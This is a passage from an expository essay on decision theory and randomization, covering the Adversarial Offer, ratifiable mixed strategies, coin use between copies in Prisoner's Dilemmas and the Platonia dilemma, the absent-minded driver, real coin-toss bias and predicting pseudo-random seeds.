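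The seller can respond by raising the prize. If z is ½ and she offers $5, he must value one box at $1.25 or more, so he buys it for $1. If she is right nine times in ten, the box he buys is full at most one time in ten, so she pays out at most $0.50 on average and makes at least $0.50 on the sale. But she has to know how suspicious he is to set the prize correctly, which the seller who watches for a toss doesn't need to know.

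### Whether punishing a coin is arbitrary

One critic in the LessWrong discussion thought it was unfair to predict and punish the use of a coin. Any theory does badly against someone who punishes people for following it, and the critic thought a rule against randomising showed nothing more than this.

The rule is much older than the Adversarial Offer. Neal reports that the first endnote of Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem includes a rule that the being leaves the opaque box empty if the chooser randomises. Neal finds this unmotivated, since people often randomise in games, and compares it to a rule that the box will be empty if the chooser uses logarithms while deciding.

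But Nozick's rule does serve a purpose. Suppose the being can foresee the odds a chooser will use but not how her coin will land, and puts the million in the box whenever she is more likely to take one box than two. If she takes one box with probability 0.51, she always finds the million there, and she gets the extra $1,000 in the 49 per cent of cases when she takes both. Her average is $1,000,490, more than the $1,000,000 an accurate being gives someone who simply takes one box.

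Neal shows how randomising also changes what the being's accuracy means. If half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, a being that can tell the two groups apart and predicts the likelier act for each is right 80 per cent of the time. But a woman who knows she is in the first group knows that the million is in the box. Once she has tossed her coin, she also knows for certain whether the being was right, because it was right only if she takes one box. The 80 per cent figure is then no longer the probability that the being foresaw her actual act, which the usual argument for taking one box needs it to be.

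A milder rule, which Neal attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, preserves the disagreement without singling out coins. If the being foresees that someone will take only one box with probability p, it puts the million in that box with probability p. An evidential theorist then sets p to 1, and a causal theorist sets it to 0. However, the being is right only half the time about someone who tosses a fair coin.

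Caspar Oesterheld answered the charge of unfairness by distinguishing what a person does from how she thinks. He agreed that her payoff shouldn't fall because she does a particular kind of arithmetic, feels wistful about her choice, or uses a coin to decide which option to evaluate first when that makes no difference to what she does. But when people may randomise, they choose a distribution over acts, meaning the probability of performing each one. Oesterheld counted that distribution as behaviour, just like the choice of a single act when no coin is available. CDT and EDT can rank distributions as easily as single acts. He thought that only theories requiring ratifiability break down when payoffs may depend arbitrarily on the distribution, and he didn't find those theories very plausible.

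This reply deals with Neal's logarithms, because two people can use different mathematics and still be equally likely to buy each box, but it doesn't cover every penalty for using a coin. A judge who picks sentences on a whim and a judge who tosses a coin may both give 20 days and 30 days equally often, but only the judge with the coin risks a reprimand. He tosses it in public and can foresee the reaction, so a theory of choice should be able to advise him about the toss. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a mathematics exam in which pupils lose marks for crossings-out. A sensible pupil does the sums on scrap paper first and treats the whole written page as her answer. In the same way, the judge has to choose both a sentence and a way of reaching it.

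Being punished for one's theory is also different from losing money to the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that anyone can invent a problem that rewards people just for following a rival theory. Followers of the disfavoured theory get less in such a problem, but they don't necessarily give up money they could have kept. The seller who watches for coins lets every buyer decline and keep all his money. A causal theorist loses money because he buys a box without tossing a coin, which the seller's rule doesn't punish.

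### A predictor who can only take samples

The critic on LessWrong would still let a predictor learn something about a person's odds by sampling. She could run his decision procedure any finite number of times and see which act comes out each time, but she would not be told directly that he randomises. This restriction is enough to guarantee that a ratifiable choice exists.

The proof is in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which is about decisions whose results depend on the chooser's odds of picking each act as well as on the act performed. Their opening example is a self-driving car. If other drivers know that a type of car almost never takes risks, they may cut in front of such cars more often, whatever a particular car does that day. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act it might select is among the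 best for someone following that policy. Harper's even mixture in Death in Damascus is an example.

They prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the odds makes only a small change in expected payoffs. A mixture is ratifiable if it uses only acts that would be best for someone who had adopted it. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that at least one such mixture exists when payoffs are continuous.

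A seller who punishes randomising as such breaks the condition. If the buyer is certain to take B1, she fills B2. If he gives B2 even one chance in a million and she can detect this, she leaves both boxes empty, so a tiny change in his odds removes the whole prize. A seller who has to rely on samples will hardly ever notice so small a chance, so she fills the boxes almost exactly as before. Bell and colleagues think sampling will often be the realistic case. Even someone who has a program's code may be unable to work out its exact odds, but can still run it and count the results.

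Suppose the seller draws two samples of the buyer's choice before she fills the boxes. She can't foresee how his own coin will land on the day. Prices and prizes are as in the original offer, and her rule is as follows:

- If both samples are "buy B1", she puts $3 in B2.
- If both are "buy B2", she puts $3 in B1.
- If both are "buy nothing", she puts $3 in each box.
- If the samples differ, she leaves both boxes empty.

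No single act is ratifiable, for the same reasons as before. Let the buyer take each box with probability q and buy nothing with probability 1 − 2q. B1 is full if both samples were B2, which has probability q², or if both were "buy nothing", which has probability (1 − 2q)². The same is true of B2 with the boxes swapped. Buying a box is therefore worth

$3 × [q² + (1 − 2q)²] − $1.

Buying nothing is worth $0. For the mixture to be ratifiable, all three acts must be equally good, so the value of a box must also be zero. This gives

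5q² − 4q + ⅔ = 0, so q = (4 − √(8/3))/10 ≈ 0.237.

The other solution is above ½, which is impossible because he would buy boxes more than 100 per cent of the time. He therefore buys each box about 23.7 per cent of the time and buys nothing about 52.7 per cent of the time. For any given box, both samples pick the other box with probability 0.056, and both are "buy nothing" with probability 0.277. The box is therefore full one time in three, and on average it holds exactly the $1 he pays for it.

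This is the only ratifiable mixture. If he more often bought nothing, while keeping the two boxes equally likely, both samples would more often be "buy nothing" and each box would be worth more than $1. If he always bought a box, choosing between them with a fair coin, each would be full only a quarter of the time, and he would do better keeping his money. If he favoured one box, the other would be the better purchase.

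A ratificationist who follows this mixture stops losing money to the seller but doesn't make any. If he instead bought each box only about 10.3 per cent of the time, a box would be full about 64 per cent of the time, and he would gain about $0.19 per offer on average. No other mixture earns more against this seller, and an evidential theorist would choose this one. It isn't ratifiable, because someone who knows he is following it thinks that each box is worth about $0.92 more than its price and wants to buy one for certain. Bell and colleagues point out that, in general, the policy with the best average result need not be ratifiable. Their theorem guarantees that the ratificationist has a ratifiable policy, but not that this policy will make him money.

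As the seller takes more samples, the buyer's ratifiable probability of declining approaches 100 per cent. If she fills the boxes only when all the samples agree, it is 89.6 per cent with ten samples and 98.9 per cent with a hundred. However many she takes, he must leave a small chance of buying. If he were certain to decline, every sample would be "buy nothing" and both boxes would be full, so he would do better to buy. In the limiting case, the seller can detect any randomising at all, and the buyer has no ratifiable choice.

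A ratifiable mixture may also be hard to reach. Bell and colleagues studied programs that learn by trying acts and updating their estimates of each act's value. They describe a problem with three acts in which only an even mixture is strongly ratifiable, but a common type of learning program tends to move away from that mixture when it gets close. A buyer who learned from experience might have the same trouble in other problems of this kind, even if he could calculate the right odds.

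The theorem doesn't apply to a seller who sees the coin. She empties the boxes after any toss she notices, however biased the coin, so the payoffs still jump. But onlookers who see only past decisions are much like samplers. If the manager's staff never see her toss a coin and know only whom she hired, they have little reason to suspect she uses one until she has treated similar pairs of applicants differently.

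## Using a coin against someone who reasons as you do

The manager's staff can react to her coin only if they find out about it. When two people reason alike, their choices are correlated even if neither learns about the other. Hofstadter (1985) compares this with arithmetic in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns. A girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they work carefully. If the girl first gets 49 and then finds her mistake, she also changes her mind about what the boy wrote, although she could not have affected it.

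Logical entanglement is a link between choices. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an extreme case in which two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whether one robot should decide as if it controlled both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself. Either way, the robots will act alike as long as their program uses no randomness.

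### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. In Hofstadter's version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with yours, defecting always pays more.

Now suppose the players are two copies of one program in identical situations. If the program picks an act outright, each copy gets $3 or $1. If the program instead sets a probability p of cooperating, and each copy tosses its own private coin, each copy expects

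3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

Hofstadter notes that each copy's expected payoff keeps rising as p, the probability of cooperating, increases, from $1 at p = 0 to $3 at p = 1. A fair coin gives each copy $2.25 on average, 75 cents less than it would get by cooperating.

Other payoffs can make the coin worthwhile. When the copies' acts differ, each copy is equally likely to be the defector, so on average each gets half the sum of the two unequal payoffs. Private coins help only if this average is more than the payoff for cooperating together, so the two unequal payoffs must add up to more than twice that payoff. In Hofstadter's version they add up to $5, which is less than twice the $3 for cooperating together.

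If the lone defector gets $10 instead of $5, the unequal payoffs add up to $10 and the formula becomes 1 + 8p − 6p². This is highest at p = ⅔, when each copy defects one time in three and expects about $3.67, about 67 cents more than if both always cooperated.

In a larger group, even slight use of private coins can greatly reduce the average payoff. Hofstadter describes a dilemma invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. If all twenty are copies of a program that never pushes, each gets $1,000. If each copy instead uses a private coin to push with probability 0.05, all twenty hold back 36 per cent of the time, and the average payoff falls to about $363.

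### How a coin can break the link

Kokotajlo warned that if you randomize, someone who was entangled with you may no longer be. This could mean that you each toss a private coin. Your reasoning still matches hers, and you both choose the same probability p, but your acts can differ. The formula 1 + 3p − p² applies here because changing p changes it for both of you.

You could also have a coin when your copy doesn't. If you let the coin decide, your act is no evidence about hers. Let r be the probability that she cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3r dollars to you on average and defecting 1 + 4r, so you would do better to defect than to toss. If she doesn't know about your coin and cooperates, a fair toss brings you $4 on average and defecting $5. But if she knows about it and can follow your reasoning, she will expect you to defect and will defect too, leaving you both with $1.

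Or the other party may cooperate only with someone whose act she can predict. She models your reasoning, and if it ends in a coin toss that she can't reproduce, she defects. Cooperating for certain would have earned you $3. With a fair coin, you get nothing if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, an average of 50 cents. Weighting the coin toward cooperating lowers that average, because she defects anyway. Her response to a toss is much the same as that of the seller who empties the boxes when she expects one.

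### Private, shared and same-seed coins

Two copies can also use a shared coin, such as a public toss that both see. Computing pseudo-random numbers from the same seed has the same effect, because both copies get identical results. The table shows what each copy gets on average with a fair coin and what it gets from the best fixed choice.

| | Best fixed choice | Private coins | Shared coin or same seed |
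|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 by pressing the same button | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $3 | $2.25 | $2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with $10 for a lone defector | $3 | $3.50 | $2 |
| Win 1 by choosing different doors | 0 | ½ | 0 |

In the button game, sharing a coin doesn't hurt the copies, because they still match. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared coin is worse than private ones. If the coin selects "cooperate" with probability p, a shared toss is worth 1 + 2p, which is p(1 − p) less than private tosses. This is because when a shared coin selects "defect", both copies defect, which is worse for them on average than having one of them, chosen at random, defect alone.

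A shared coin is more useful if the copies can tell themselves apart. Suppose one is in room 1, the other is in room 2, and each knows which room it is in. Their program can have the copy in room 1 defect on heads and the copy in room 2 defect on tails, while the other cooperates. A lone defector gets $10 and the cooperator gets nothing, so each copy averages $5. This works only if the copy that has to cooperate does so, even though it could get $1 by defecting.

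Copies of a program can easily mistake a same-seed coin for a private one, because copying a program usually copies its seed as well. Two copies that need to choose different doors might each generate a random number, believe they have an even chance of succeeding, and then choose the same door every time. To differ, they need something that isn't part of the copy, such as a serial number or a physical die in each room. Computers on early Ethernet networks also needed to differ when two of them began transmitting on the same cable at once. Each waited a random time before trying again, since equal waits would have caused another collision.

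### Programs that simulate each other

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. A simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. Two players who both submit this program cooperate, but if one of them rewrites a line without changing what the program does, both defect.

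A program that runs its opponent and responds to the result is less fragile, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a coin. His program cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. If two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates at once, and then every program in the chain cooperates too. With ε at 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average. So a private coin can also make it possible for two programs to cooperate.

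With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, simulates those rounds, and then responds to what the others did in them. Each simulation covers an earlier round than the one before it, so the process ends.

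With this shared sequence, the programs can sustain any average payoffs that are possible with a shared coin and that give each player more than the others could hold her to. They can also punish private randomizing. If a simulated program consults its private random numbers, the simulation records this instead of the program's action, and the other programs can treat it as a defection.

Without shared numbers, a player can sometimes profit from a private coin. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects takes 14, but at most two can succeed, and any pirate who cooperated gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each, whatever the third does.

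Suppose the first pirate submits a program that uses a private random number to defect with probability ¾. The second pirate's program can simulate hers, but only with its own random numbers, so the simulation shows her defecting three times in four, but not necessarily when she really does. The same is true of the third pirate's program, independently of the second's. If each program hires a lawyer when its simulation shows a defection, both do so only 9 times in 16, and the first pirate averages 10¾ pieces. If they defect instead, she averages about 10⅔. Either way, she gets more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. With shared random numbers, the other two would both hire a lawyer whenever she defected, and she would get 9.

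In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, whether this kind of cheating pays depends on the same condition as before. If a program defects with probability q by a private coin, the other program can detect this with probability at most q, and not always on the right occasions. If it detects the cheating as often as it can and defects in response, the cheat averages 3 − q − q² dollars in the ordinary version, less than the $3 for cooperating. But if a lone defector gets $10, a program that defects one time in three averages at least $3.67, so programs of this kind can't enforce full cooperation without shared numbers.

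### When everyone would like to be the exception

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a harder version of the two doors. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who can't contact each other. Each can win $1 billion by being the only one to send him a telegram within 48 hours. If all twenty reason alike and nobody uses a die, either all of them send a telegram or none do, so nobody wins.

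Suppose instead that each of them sends a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one arrives is

20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹,

which is highest at p = 1/20. Each thinker should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. There is then a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. Each thinker has just under a 2 per cent chance of winning, which is worth about $19 million on average.

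Many people told Hofstadter that a thinker whose die lands badly might as well send a telegram anyway, since she can't win without one. He replied that someone who would do this never really decided to follow the die. If all twenty would do it, all twenty telegrams arrive. He suggested that a person who doubted her own willpower could imagine a button that rolls the die and carries out the result immediately.

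### A driver who cannot remember

A person's choice can also be linked to her own choice at another time. In a 1997 puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver is going home along a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to her, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches the second she won't remember passing the first.

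Without a coin, she must do the same thing at both exits. If she always leaves, she leaves at the first and gets 0, and if she always drives on, she gets 1. With a coin that makes her drive on with probability p, she expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected value is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3. This is more than she would get by always exiting or always continuing, because separate tosses let her act differently at the two exits. She has to toss again at each exit. If she tossed once before setting out and followed the result at both exits, she would be using a shared coin and could not average more than 1.

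The coin makes up for part of what she has forgotten. If she could remember only whether she had already passed an exit, she would drive past the first one, leave at the second and get 4. Icard (2019) argues in *Why Be Random?* that limited memory is one of only two good reasons to randomize. The other is that a randomized option is sometimes the best one a person knows of. Icard uses earlier results from computer science and statistics to describe general conditions under which a random device helps an agent with finite memory. It helps even if she can work out the best course of action without any effort.

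Suppose someone is looking for a key that is in one of ten drawers, but she can't remember which drawers she has opened. If she follows a fixed rule, she opens the same drawer every time and probably never finds the key. If she picks a drawer at random each time, she finds it after ten attempts on average. With a perfect memory, she would need an average of 5.5 attempts.

Icard accepts the averaging argument against coins, which applies to sequences of acts as well as single acts. A person with enough memory could carry out the best sequence without a coin, but the driver can't follow "drive on, then leave" because she doesn't know which exit she has reached.

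### What the decision theories advise

The main decision theories disagree about what the copies should do even when nobody has a coin. As Soares and Levinstein explain, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects against her psychological twin because her choice has no effect on the twin's. A coin doesn't change this. If the twin cooperates with probability r, defecting is worth 1 + r dollars more than cooperating, so she always defects. Two followers of CDT therefore get $1 each, even in the version where private coins could have brought them $3.67.

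An evidential decision theorist expects her twin to choose the same odds as she does, so she cooperates for certain in the ordinary dilemma, and with probability ⅔ if a lone defector gets $10. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) makes the same choices for a different reason. The odds are the output of a decision procedure that both twins run, so by choosing them she settles the odds both will use, but not how either coin lands.

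A causal theorist can grant that twins who cooperate end up richer, just as *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. She can still think that you should defect and that having a cooperative twin is good luck.

An evidential theorist also has to decide whether to obey the coin once she has seen it. In the $10 version, obeying is better whichever result she sees. If her coin selects "cooperate" and she obeys, her twin still cooperates two times in three, so her expected payoff is $2. If she defects instead, she should expect her twin to ignore a "cooperate" result too, so both defect and she gets $1. If her coin selects "defect", obeying has an expected payoff of $7. Cooperating would get her only $3, because her twin would also cooperate whatever its own coin showed.

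In the Platonia dilemma, a player whose die tells her not to send a telegram has no reason to obey it. If she holds back, she gets nothing. If she sends one and the others reason as she does, all twenty telegrams arrive and she also gets nothing. So if there is even a small chance that the others will obey their dice, she should send. A causal decision theorist has a stronger reason to send, because if the other nineteen obey their dice, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of them has sent a telegram.

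Hofstadter's solution therefore depends on choosing a plan before the roll and keeping to it. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which ranks whole plans by how good they looked beforehand. Someone who ranks plans this way strictly prefers "send only on a good roll" and does not send after a bad one.

### A causal theorist who might be the copy

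A causal theorist might also reach the driver's best plan. Suppose she intends to drive on with probability ⅔ at each exit. She reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when she sees an exit, she might give probability 3/5 to its being the first and 2/5 to its being the second. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 if this is the first exit, because she then follows her plan at the second, and 1 if this is the second. Its expected value is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. Neither act looks better, so the plan is ratifiable.

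Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with beliefs like these, the best advance plan is always ratifiable in problems of this kind. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the result extends to choices linked by prediction or similarity. They treat the other party as someone who runs simulations of you. You then can't be sure whether you are the real you or a simulation, and if you are a simulation, you can affect what the other party does.

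Suppose a woman in the $10 Prisoner's Dilemma thinks she is equally likely to be real or a simulation whose act her twin will copy. Either way, she cares about her real self's payoff. She plans to cooperate with probability ⅔. If she is real, cooperating costs her $5 on average compared with defecting. If she is the simulation, it gains her real self $5. These effects cancel out, so CDT permits this plan, which is worth $3.67. In the ordinary dilemma, the possible gain is always larger than the possible cost, so she cooperates for certain.

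Cooper and colleagues' own example involves a looser link. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each has to decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her from forming memories and faces the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea values the outcomes at 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. She thinks Theodora is like her but less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

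1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times before each decision and copied what most of the simulations did five times in six. Since Theodora decides twice, there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea therefore gives herself a one in seven chance of being real.

With these beliefs, CDT permits Dorothea three plans: defecting for certain, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best plan and is worth about 2.19 to her, while cooperating for certain and defecting for certain are each worth about 2.08. A coin helps because Theodora's behaviour hardly changes when p is close to 1, so Dorothea can defect occasionally and lose little. But CDT also permits the worst plan, cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68.

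It also requires that the simulations randomize independently once the odds are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that they can't drop this assumption. In the $10 dilemma, twins with same-seed coins, which always agree, can do no better than cooperate for certain and get $3 each. But a causal theorist who plans to do this, and who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, sees that defecting could gain her $7 or lose her only $3. Before she has seen her random number, the only plan she finds ratifiable is to cooperate with probability ⅔. With matching coins, she gets $2.33 on average from that plan.

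The method also needs the other party's behaviour to change smoothly with your odds, so it can fail against someone who cooperates with a predictable partner but defects against one who randomizes even slightly. A causal theorist may also reject the beliefs the method relies on. Theodora might resemble Dorothea because they grew up together, without simulating her. Dorothea would then need some reason to suspect that she exists only in her sister's head.

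### Are people alike enough?

Hofstadter tested how similarly people choose by sending a letter to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend's choice counted as a move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with the same payoffs as before. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He hoped they would see that people who reason alike must choose alike, and so cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

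The friends reasoned about the problem in different ways. Dorothy Denning defected because defecting always paid at least as well, but her husband Peter cooperated. The philosopher Dan Dennett cooperated because he would rather be the victim of a swindle than the swindler, and Charles Brenner cooperated because he didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. Chris Morgan tossed a coin and cooperated because of how it landed.

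For an evidential theorist, cooperating makes sense only if the similarity is fairly strong. If another person makes the same choice as you with probability m, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice 56 per cent of the time.

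That figure doesn't settle what a friend should have expected before the results came in, because her own choice was also evidence about people like her. Suppose she thought every possible share of cooperators equally likely. She should then have expected another friend to cooperate with probability ⅔ if she cooperated herself, and ⅓ if she defected. Even so, her expected winnings were $2.33 a game from defecting and only $2 from cooperating. For someone who has since learned that six of the twenty cooperated, her own choice is even weaker evidence. By the same calculation, choosing to cooperate raises the probability that the next person will cooperate only from about 30 to 35 per cent.

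Scott Buresh, one of the friends, wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He guessed that he was typical and predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. The prediction was right, but he himself defected. Perhaps the friends were more like copies with private coins than copies that always match, since they felt similar pressures but made different choices. If so, raising his own odds of cooperating would have raised everyone's earnings only if the others would have raised theirs for the same reason. He had good evidence that they shared his doubts, but none that they would also raise their odds.

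A follower of FDT needs this further step too. People may choose alike because they grew up in the same town or read the same magazine, but in her view this matters only if the same decision procedure produced their choices. Most of the six friends who cooperated don't seem to have used the procedure Hofstadter had in mind. Kokotajlo expects such links to matter more for acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate bargain by reasoning about each other.

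Hofstadter also invited readers of *Scientific American* to enter a lottery that rewarded the right use of a coin. They could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think about it carefully. If each had rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and sent in one entry only if a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

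More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million, and 14 claimed a googolplex, a number with more digits than anyone could write out. The prize shrank to practically nothing. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled dice to decide whether to enter and had stayed out because of the result. Others may have done the same without telling him, so he couldn't count how many had followed the best plan.

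## Facing someone who can predict the coin

Hofstadter's readers needed dice that would land differently for different people, but nobody was trying to predict the rolls. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller has a good reason to predict the buyer's coin. If he lets the coin pick his box, he gains $0.50 on average when she can't predict it at all and loses his whole dollar when she always can. In practice, she may be able to predict it some of the time.

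Let r be the probability that she correctly foresees which box the coin will select. She puts $3 in the other box, so the buyer finds the money with probability 1 − r. His average result in dollars is

3(1 − r) − 1,

which is positive only if r is below 2/3. As when she predicts the buyer's own choices, a smaller edge is enough if she lowers the prize:

| Chance that she foresees the result | Buyer's average result with a $3 prize | Prize at which both break even |
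|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | $2.00 |
| 0.51 | +$0.47 | $2.04 |
| 0.6 | +$0.20 | $2.50 |
| 2/3 | $0 | $3.00 |
| 0.75 | −$0.25 | $4.00 |

An evidential decision theorist tosses the coin if the prize is above break-even and keeps his dollar if it is below. The traveller in Death in Damascus can't opt out, so a coin that is much easier to predict may still be useful to her. If Death correctly predicts her own choice of city with probability a and the coin with probability r, she should pay any price below (a − r) × $1,000 for the coin. A coin that Death predicts nine times in ten is worth up to $90 to her if Death would otherwise find her 99 times in 100. With a $3 prize, the same coin would lose the box buyer an average of 70 cents per purchase.

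A buyer who insists on a ratifiable choice has to give up the coin at a much lower r. If he is sure he will toss a fair coin, he thinks each box is equally likely to be full, so picking one himself is worth $0.50. The toss is worth less than that whenever r is above ½, so any predictability makes it unratifiable, even though tossing still gains him money on average when r is below 2/3.

### Tossing a real coin

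A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, so someone who knew exactly how it left the thumb could work out how it would land. People can't foresee the result because tiny differences in the toss change it. But a hand-tossed coin wobbles, so it spends slightly more of its flight with its original side up. The mathematicians Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated in 2007 that it would land on that side about 51 per cent of the time.

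Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people filmed themselves tossing coins of 44 kinds. The coins landed on the side they started from 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. They came up heads 50.0 per cent of the time, so someone who didn't know the starting side would have had no edge.

The rate varied between people. One person's coins landed on the starting side in 60.1 per cent of 2,800 tosses, while several people showed no bias towards it. The bias also seemed to shrink with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the rate began at about 51.5 per cent and that the bias might almost disappear after 10,000 tosses, or about ten hours. People who toss coins only to settle decisions will rarely have had that much practice. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some of them might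 have influenced the results, though Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely.

Someone who could see the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would win about $19 on average. The seller of boxes has a harder task because she must fill them the day before. She needs to know, for example, that the buyer always starts with heads up and that heads means B1. If she does, and he is an average tosser, she can offer a prize of $2.02 and make about 0.6 cents a sale. Against the person with the 60.1 per cent rate, she could offer $2.40 and make about 4 cents. With the original $3 prize, both buyers would still gain money by tossing.

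The buyer can remove most of her edge by tossing twice. He starts with heads up both times, then buys B1 if the two results match and B2 if they differ. If each toss lands on its starting side with probability ½ + e, the results match with probability

(½ + e)² + (½ − e)² = ½ + 2e².

The chance that the two results match is about 50.01 per cent for the average tosser and 52.0 per cent for the most biased one. The tosser must turn the coin back to heads before the second toss. If he starts it from the side it just landed on, the results match whenever the second toss lands on its starting side, and the seller regains her full edge.

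### Numbers from a short seed

The results of a phone's number generator may depend on very little that is unknown. Suppose Ann plays 100 rounds of matching pennies against Bob and gets all her plays from a program whose seed is the time of day in milliseconds. There are 86.4 million possible seeds, so she is following one of at most 86.4 million lists of plays. Bob knows the program and can generate every list.

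*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows how Ann's opponent can use the lists. In each round he assumes that she will do what most of the remaining lists do next. After she plays, he crosses out the lists that were wrong.

If the remaining lists are evenly split, Bob gains nothing on average in that round, but he can cross out half of them. If they all agree, he crosses out none but is certain to win a point. An uneven split gives him part of each benefit. Measure his progress by the points he wins plus the number of times he halves the set of lists. Budinich and Fortnow prove that this total rises by at least 1 a round on average, however the lists are split. If Ann's seed contains the equivalent of k fair coin tosses, Bob can halve the set only k times, so over n rounds he wins at least

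n − k

points on average. A simple example reaches this minimum exactly. If Ann has two tosses for four rounds and plays the two results twice over, Bob breaks even on average in the first two rounds and wins both of the others.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* extends the result to sources other than fair coins. It measures a source's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 1 for a fair toss. A seed with 86.4 million equally likely values has an entropy of 26.4, so Bob wins at least 73 points in 100 rounds on average. If he also knows to within a second when Ann started the program, only about 1,000 seeds are possible, and he wins at least 90.

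When either player has fewer than n tosses for n rounds, the game has no exact equilibrium, but it can still have an approximate one. With 80 tosses each, Ann and Bob can play at random for 80 rounds, after which Ann always plays heads and Bob alternates between heads and tails. Neither could then gain more than 20 points by changing strategy.

These results assume that Bob can examine every possible list, and a longer seed makes that impractical. A seed of 128 fair tosses has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. But Bob might find a shortcut, depending on the program.

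To rule out shortcuts, cryptographers use one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Many people believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do exist, a program can stretch a short random seed into a long list of plays that no efficient opponent can predict noticeably better than chance. An opponent is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. Budinich and Fortnow show that players with this limit on computing time can come very close to equilibrium in long games with relatively few coin tosses, for example a number that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They also prove that this is impossible if one-way functions don't exist.

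A player with more computing time than her opponent can manage with even fewer tosses. Under a further assumption about which problems are hard, if her opponent's computing time has a fixed limit and she can compute for long enough, she needs only a number of tosses proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An opponent who can compute for longer than that limit may be able to predict her plays.

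If Bob can read the seed from Ann's phone, he can predict her coin, however hard the coin would be to predict without it. The seller of boxes, by contrast, has to predict on Monday what the buyer's program will do on Tuesday. If the program always starts from the same stored number, she needs only a copy of the program and that number. But if it takes its seed from the moment the buyer presses a button, she would have to predict that moment to a thousandth of a second.

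### Programs that guess what people will do

People who choose without a randomizing device leave patterns that fairly simple programs can find. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* describes a program that plays matching pennies. The player touches a blue circle or a yellow square on a screen, and loses if the program predicted that choice. The program uses four types of algorithm to look for patterns, including in how the player switches between the targets. A player whose choices it can't predict wins half the time.

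The program can exploit a player's tendency to repeat a choice that has just won and abandon one that has just lost. If she repeats her choice after 60 per cent of wins and switches after 60 per cent of losses, the program predicts her correctly in 60 per cent of rounds and she wins only 40 per cent, even if she touches the circle and the square equally often.

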